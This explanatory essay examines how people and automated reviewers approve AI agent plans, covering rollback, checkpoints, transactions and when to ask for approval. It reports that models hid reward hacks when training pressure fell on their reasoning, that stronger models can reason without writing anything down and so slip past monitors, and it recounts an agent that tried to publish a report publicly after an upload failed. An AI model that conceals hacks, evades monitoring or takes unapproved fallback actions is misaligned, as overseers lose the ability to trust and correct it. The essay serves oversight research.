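Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text might reveal intentions that the stated plan omits. Claude Code and Codex withhold this reasoning from their reviewing models, but developers use it to monitor agents.

A model's stated reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured how often models justified an answer after the fact. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode on. Newer models have replaced all of these, and a model that explains its answers truthfully may still not predict its actions reliably.

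Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on the reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

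Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the same run. If the hacks themselves increased by as much, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, though anyone who counted only its admissions would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in admissions.

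A penalty on the final output alone might have a similar effect. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* explains how this could happen. A model's answer depends on the reasoning before it, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, and training then reinforces both. If a company trained an agent on whether approvers accepted its declared plans, the agent's private reasoning could also start to look more acceptable, even if its actions didn't change.

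Stronger models also need to write less down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one test, they measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models reached about six minutes at most. An agent with this ability could work out a short plan without writing any of it down, though the test does not show how often agents do so.

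OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The paper examines how well models reason without writing their reasoning down and how well they can control what they write. Better initial training and some design changes made models better at reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect.

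### Predicting later output from internal activity

Researchers have also looked for plans in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. In *Future Lens* (2023), Koyena Pal and colleagues tried to predict what a small model, GPT-J-6B, would write beyond the next word from its internal state at a single point in a text. Using some layers of the network, their predictions matched the model's own about 48% of the time.

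Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found more direct evidence of planning in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet, possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

These experiments cover a few words or a line of verse, while a rebuild may come many steps and several tool outputs after the approver's decision. Even in principle, a model's internal activity at the time of approval can't contain an error message the model hasn't yet received. It might show that an agent doesn't intend to rebuild, but it can't show that the build will crash or that the agent will find a good reason to change its mind. Users would also need the developer's help, since they normally can't access a commercial model's internal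 activity.

### Letting software carry out the plan

An approver who doubts that the agent will follow its plan can approve the whole sequence of commands and have another program run exactly those commands without consulting the agent again. The simplest version is to join a deletion and a rebuild with `&&`. The program also has to prevent changes to whatever the commands refer to. For example, `npm run build` runs whatever script is in the project's settings file at that moment, so an agent could edit the file after approval and make the same command do something else.

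A fixed sequence can't adapt to surprises. Suppose an obstacle, such as an unavailable library server, sometimes blocks the planned rebuild. An unbound agent rebuilds successfully in 90% of cases without an obstacle and finds another way in 60% of cases with one. The fixed sequence always succeeds without an obstacle and always fails with one. Under a third arrangement, software runs the fixed sequence but returns control to the agent at an obstacle, and the approver allows the agent's alternative, which again works 60% of the time. With the earlier loss of 40 for the deletion and gain of 50 for a rebuild, the deletion is worth:

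| Arrangement | Obstacle in 10% of cases | Obstacle in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unbound agent | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixed sequence | 5 | −5 |
| Fixed sequence, with renewed approval at an obstacle | 8 | 4 |

The fixed sequence is better than the unbound agent only if obstacles occur in fewer than one case in seven. The last row leaves out the loss from asking again, which includes the effort of reaching the approver and the effect of leaving the folder empty in the meantime. Each renewal gains 30 on average, so it is worthwhile unless that loss is greater than 30.

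The approver could also accept some alternatives in advance, such as "if the server is down, use the other one, and if that fails too, restore the copy". The program can then react without waiting for approval. But the approver has more to read, and the alternatives cover only the problems that somebody foresaw.

Oota and colleagues provide some evidence on how much binding agents to a plan hurts their performance. They tried just showing agents their plans, using software to hold them to a fixed plan, and using software that let them revise the remaining steps as they went. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

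| Tasks and model | Plan shown but not enforced | Fixed plan enforced | Plan revised along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, DeepSeek | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% |
| Household, Qwen | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.2% |
| Household, Gemma | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| Repairs, DeepSeek | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| Repairs, Qwen | 22.3% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| Repairs, Gemma | 12.6% | 24.7% | 17.0% |

For household chores, where an agent often doesn't know in advance which surface holds the object it needs, revising the plan worked better for all three models. For repairs, two of the three did better with a fixed plan. Across all four sets of tasks, revising worked better in seven of the twelve comparisons. Enforcing the plan usually worked better than only showing it, but DeepSeek's success rate on WebArena fell from 47.2% to 37.2% when the software held it to a fixed plan.

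Even when agents were bound to a fixed household plan, they completed every step within the action limit in only 54–73% of tasks. The benchmarks also count an agent that stopped halfway the same as one that never started, so an approver considering a deletion has to account separately for the loss if the rest of the plan is not finished.

In the study's best result, DeepSeek rose from 48% to 92% on household chores when software tried several plans, each from a freshly reset environment, and kept the most promising attempt. An agent that deletes a team's only working build can't reset its environment and try another plan.

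### Approval that lapses

Software can also leave the agent in control and withdraw the approval if the agent departs from its plan. This would work well for the airline agent. Suppose the approver accepts a plan to upgrade the cabin and then change the flight. If the agent later wants to move the passenger back to basic economy, it has to ask again because that step wasn't in the plan, and the approver then sees what the upgrade was for.

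Letting approval lapse when the agent departs from its plan barely helps with the build folder. An agent that deletes the files and then stops never requests a step outside the plan, so the approver has nothing to refuse, and the files still don't get rebuilt. If the agent might not finish, the approver needs a program that starts the rebuild itself, or at least one that alerts somebody if the rebuild doesn't happen.

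The designer must also decide which departures from the plan end the approval. Under the rule Oota and colleagues used, approval would have lapsed in 55–88% of runs on three of their four sets of tasks, often because of a harmless omission. A narrower rule would let the approver name the steps the approval depends on, allow the agent to read and search freely, and require a new request for any other change.

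If the agent revises its plan partway through, the approver has to judge the new plan from the present situation. Once the folder is empty, a different rebuild with a 60% chance of success is worth 30, and the approver should allow it. At the start, the same 60% chance would have made the deletion worth −10. An agent can therefore get a deletion approved with an optimistic plan and then get a worse plan approved, whether or not it intended this.

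The approver can allow for this only when judging the next deletion, by including the agent's past changes of plan in the estimated probability that it will complete the rebuild. If half of an agent's rebuilds go as declared and the agent replaces the other half with alternatives that work 60% of the time, that probability is 0.8, and deleting the folder is worth no more than leaving it alone.

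## What happens when a plan is stopped partway, and when should approval be asked?

An approver can also be the reason a plan fails. Suppose the agent never makes a mistake, but its rebuild takes three steps that each need approval: downloading the libraries, running the build and installing the result. If the approver grants each request with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the completion probability is 0.9³, or 0.729. Deleting the build folder is then worth

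−40 + 50 × 0.729 = −3.55,

and the approver should refuse it because of their own later refusals. With two later requests the deletion would still be worth 0.5. With three, each needs a chance of at least 93% or so.

These refusals are harder to predict when a colleague handles the later requests, because the colleague may not know that the old build has been deleted.

An approver who considers all three requests before allowing the deletion does better. If the same objections come up with the same probability, a refusal now causes no loss, and the plan goes ahead in 72.9% of cases, gaining 10 each time, for an average of 7.29. But this works only for objections that the approver can foresee, which rules out something like a security warning that appears during the download.

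### Wrongful blocks in a long task

Automated reviewers refuse much less often than one time in ten, but they review many more steps. At the 0.4% wrongful-block rate of Claude Code's reviewer, and if its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in 500 reviewed calls is

1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The errors are probably not independent, because a reviewer that misjudges a command is likely to misjudge similar ones. The blocks would then cluster in fewer tasks.

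Most of those blocks would also happen at harmless moments. In the build folder example, a block can leave the team without a working copy only if it comes after the deletion and before the rebuild finishes. With one review in that gap, a 0.4% chance of a block lowers the value of the deletion by 0.2. A perfect agent's probability of completing the plan would fall below 0.8 only if there were at least 56 reviews in the gap.

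Letting the agent look for another method after a block helps further. If it gets past nine in ten wrongful blocks, the chance that a wrongful block stops a 500-call task falls from 87% to 18%. According to Anthropic, auto mode switches to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Independent errors at a rate of 0.4% would almost never produce three in a row, so such a run probably means that the agent keeps trying something the reviewer objects to, rightly or wrongly.

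Perhaps few sessions reach 500 calls. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a denial. If every denial were wrongful and the rate were 0.4%, that would correspond to about 26 reviewed calls per session.

A second attempt can be worse than the first. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A reviewer stopped the attempt. An agent's fallback therefore needs review as much as its original plan.

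### What a half-finished plan leaves behind

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to book a flight, a hotel and a car. It books the flight and the hotel, but the car booking fails. The user has now paid for two parts of a trip that can't go ahead as planned, although each booking looked sensible when the agent made it.

Sometimes nobody knows how far the plan got. Suppose an agent charges a customer 1,200 dollars for a subscription and the connection drops before the payment service replies. If the charge failed, the agent should repeat it. If it succeeded, repeating it bills the customer twice. The request looks the same to an approver in both cases. (Retrying after a reviewer's block doesn't carry this risk, because the blocked call never ran.)

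*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of fault by running each task twice, once normally and once with a lost reply. The main experiment covered 2,880 such pairs across 12 business workflows. Agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs. In pairs where the normal run succeeded, the run with the lost reply also succeeded 46.72% of the time. When the software simply repeated failed calls, 53.33% of runs produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

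Sah and colleagues ran their main experiment on two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but two commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. The results also depend heavily on the software around the model. One remedy is to attach an *idempotency key* to each request, a label that lets the server recognise and ignore repeats. In the three workflows where the server supported such keys, agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. Recovery in subscription renewals, for example, rose from 40% to 100%. Most of the servers ignored the keys, however, so recovery across all 12 workflows rose only from 42.77% to 53.49%, a difference that could be due to chance.

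A log kept on the agent's side barely helped, with recovery at 43.89%. Such a log shows that the agent sent the request, but not whether the server carried it out. An approver should therefore have the server checked before allowing a repeat.

### Making it safer to stop

The backup described earlier also protects against the approver's own refusals. With a copy of the folder, stopping partway costs 2 instead of 40.

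| Arrangement, with three approvals at 0.9 each | Value of the deletion |
|---|---|
| Approvals after the deletion, no backup | −3.55 |
| Approvals after the deletion, with a backup | 6.75 |
| All approvals before the deletion | 7.29 |

A *checkpoint* extends this idea from one folder to the agent's whole working environment. Restoring only the files can confuse the agent, because it may still have a record of deleting a folder that now exists again. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context and environment together, but keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent can use what it learned. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can ask to return to an earlier state. It must give a concrete reason, and after the return it keeps a lesson about what went wrong.

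A *transaction*, an idea from databases, either takes effect completely or not at all. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to an agent's whole task in *Cordon*. Cordon makes local changes in a private copy of the workspace, where the agent can read them as if they were real. It queues messages and other outside actions. At the end, it checks the changes, the queued actions and the information that led to them as one unit, then either makes the changes real and releases the actions, or discards everything.

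Under this arrangement, the agent would delete and rebuild the folder in the private copy, and the team would keep its old build until the new one was ready. An approver could then inspect the finished rebuild instead of having to predict how it would turn out.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which several steps combined to cause harm. In one pattern, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and sends the summary to a chat channel. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45 workflows. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before anything took effect. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon tracks, so its perfect score is less surprising. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as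 without it.

They also had Cordon undo five scripted failures. The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work in all 15 checks. Rollback is this fast because nothing has left the private copy. Once Cordon releases a message, it can't take it back and can only record what happened so that someone can deal with the consequences. If the system crashes while a command is running, a person may have to work out how far the command got.

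Holding back outside actions also doesn't suit tasks where one step has to take effect before the next can begin. An agent can't act on the reply to an email it hasn't sent, and the airline agent couldn't change a flight while the upgrade that allowed the change was still waiting in a queue.

For such tasks, designers can pair each action with a *compensating action* that makes up for it. Database researchers proposed this in 1987 under the name *saga*. If an action fails, the system carries out the compensating actions for the earlier ones in reverse order. In the trip example, it would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

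Perera and colleagues built this into a program that logs every tool call. After a failure, the program retries if the fault seems temporary, then looks for an alternative, and finally undoes the completed steps. It tells the agent about these actions so that the agent doesn't, for example, charge a fee for a change that has been undone. They report that on complex problems the program was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery methods that rely on a language model to replan, both in time and in the amount of text the models processed.

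Other systems rely more on the model to undo actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it designs the workflow, and STRATUS has an "Undo Agent" that keeps a stack of executed actions and can reverse them.

If Perera and colleagues' program finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This can be wrong, because an action may lack a compensating action when nothing can reverse it, as with an email that someone has already read. An approver should therefore treat a missing compensating action as a reason for more care.

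Compensation also rarely restores the original state exactly. The traveller who cancels a ticket still loses the 50-dollar fee. *NaSh* (2025) notes that some services may let users undo an action only for a limited time, or without refunding the payment. It proposes that every service report these conditions with its result, and that a chain of services pass on the earliest deadline. If the hotel accepts free cancellations until six o'clock and the airline until midnight, the approver has to decide about the car before six.

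Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for undoing effects on the outside world, such as a payment, were even rarer.

### Raising doubts before the work begins

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models advises them to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it midway, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. It compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline a worrying operation rather than stop partway through.

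In the build folder example, whether the agent should stop depends on when it discovers a problem. Suppose it realises that the new build will cause 30 of harm elsewhere. If it hasn't deleted anything yet, going ahead is worth 10 − 30 = −20 and leaving the folder alone is worth 0, so it should not start. If the folder is already empty, stopping leaves the team at −40 and finishing leaves it at −20, so the agent should finish. Before the deletion, the agent should drop the plan if the harm exceeds 10, but afterwards the harm would have to exceed 50.

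This calculation covers only the harm done to the people who accepted the risk. An agent that discovers halfway through a payment run that it is helping with a fraud should not finish the run just to keep the accounts tidy. The constitution says only that Claude should "ideally" raise its concerns first, and it describes declining to continue as preferable to more drastic action.

An unfinished task does not give an agent the right to carry on. If someone with the proper authority tells Claude to stop partway through an action, the constitution allows it to disagree openly but not to resist through lies or sabotage. If the build folder is empty when the user orders a stop, the agent should warn them that stopping now leaves no working copy, and then do as the user says.

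An agent can also ask for approval too often. Anthropic says Claude is less useful when it checks in more than necessary on simple tasks.

### Shannon's rule for choosing the moment

Chess programmers faced a similar problem of timing. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) proposed a rough score for a position that counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for things like weak pawns. But he warned that the score applies only in "relatively quiescent" positions. If White has just captured Black's queen and Black is about to capture White's in return, the score is meaningless because White's nine-point lead will disappear on the next move.

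Shannon considered adding terms to the score to allow for exchanges in progress, but thought it better to follow the likely moves until the position settled down and score it then.

Between deleting the build folder and rebuilding it, the agent is in the middle of an exchange. The team has lost 40 and hasn't yet received the 50. An approver asked to decide then sees a bad position and a request to do more of whatever caused it. The quiet moments, when no exchange is under way, are before the deletion and after the rebuild.

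A good time to ask for approval is a quiet moment, when very little would be lost if the approver said no and nobody touched the task again. For a risky step, the best time is usually the last quiet moment before it. By then the agent can have checked that the library server is working and prepared the exact commands, so the approver has more information than at the start of the task.

An agent that asks for approval at fixed intervals, such as after every tenth step, will sometimes ask between the deletion and the rebuild. Similarly, a chess program that always looks the same number of moves ahead will sometimes stop in the middle of an exchange.

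Unlike a chess program, which only simulates an exchange of pieces before choosing a move, the agent actually deletes files. If an approver waits for the next safe stopping point, the damage may already be done, so users still need a way to interrupt the agent. When safe stopping points are far apart, the agent can create one by making a backup, since an empty folder with a copy next to it is a reasonably safe place to stop.

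Chess players can also see on the board which captures are possible. But the airline agent's work looks finished once the passenger has an upgraded ticket and a new flight, although the agent may not have downgraded the ticket yet.

### How people respond to plans and to single requests

According to Anthropic's figures from August 2026, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more and click through permission prompts out of habit.

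That may be right, but the percentages are hard to compare. A task has one plan and often many permission requests. If users refused 3% of requests independently, a task with 16 of them would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal. People may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to harm, such as preferring another design or noticing that they forgot to mention something, and a plan is easy to change before work has begun. By contrast, most permission requests are for routine commands that should be approved.

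Anthropic also ran an experiment on attention. It hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though the dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

| | Stopped the dangerous command |
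|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode's reviewer | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change with the length of the session.

This is good evidence that people who see prompt after prompt stop reading them. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could judge a step that depends on what follows. The planted commands were plainly dangerous, so testers only had to notice them. Other steps, such as deleting a build folder, look dangerous but are often right, and the experiment did not measure how often testers or the reviewer would wrongly refuse them. The testers also had none of their own work at risk. Anthropic sells the product that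 did well in the comparison, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

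Frequent prompts also lead users to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. An approver who gets ten requests at well-chosen moments may therefore prevent more harm than one who gets two hundred, though Anthropic did not test this in its experiment.

### Reviewing plans, steps or both

People who pay more attention to plans might still miss the faults in them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examined this with 248 participants. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model long since replaced, wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each step, some could do both and some could do neither.

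The table shows how often the agent reached a correct result.

| Task | No review | Steps only | Plan only | Plan and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (faulty plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting an alarm (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan, agent often chose the wrong itinerary) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

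The differences in the averages were not statistically significant, but the individual tasks show where each kind of review can help. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. People could add the missing transaction by editing the plan, but not by correcting individual steps. In the trip task, the plan was fine, and only people who checked the steps could catch the wrong itinerary.

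Participants who could edit the plan also made it worse, on average, in the three tasks that began with a sound one, and in the alarm task this led to more failures. A high rejection rate like the 39% in Claude Code therefore doesn't show that users are rejecting the right plans.

Participants were poor at telling good plans from bad ones. On the three tasks with faulty plans, between 3% and 27% of participants, depending on the task and the group, correctly said they did not trust the plan. He and colleagues suggest the plans were convincing because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the task required. Letting people edit a plan did not make them better at judging it. Reviewing both plans and steps also took more mental effort, and participants who reviewed a stage felt less confident about it.

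He and colleagues conclude that checking steps brought more consistent benefits than editing plans. But their participants were working on someone else's errands and had only a small bonus at stake. They also could not edit the plan once the agent had started, so someone who noticed the missing currency transaction during execution could not add it. A developer who reviews a plan for a familiar project might do better.

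Even with a high-quality plan, the agent failed in 235 of 717 cases, nearly always because it filled in a wrong detail or could not produce a valid action. One task was to repay a credit card from a savings account. A user can approve that plan at the start, but the account number and amount are worth checking again just before the transfer.
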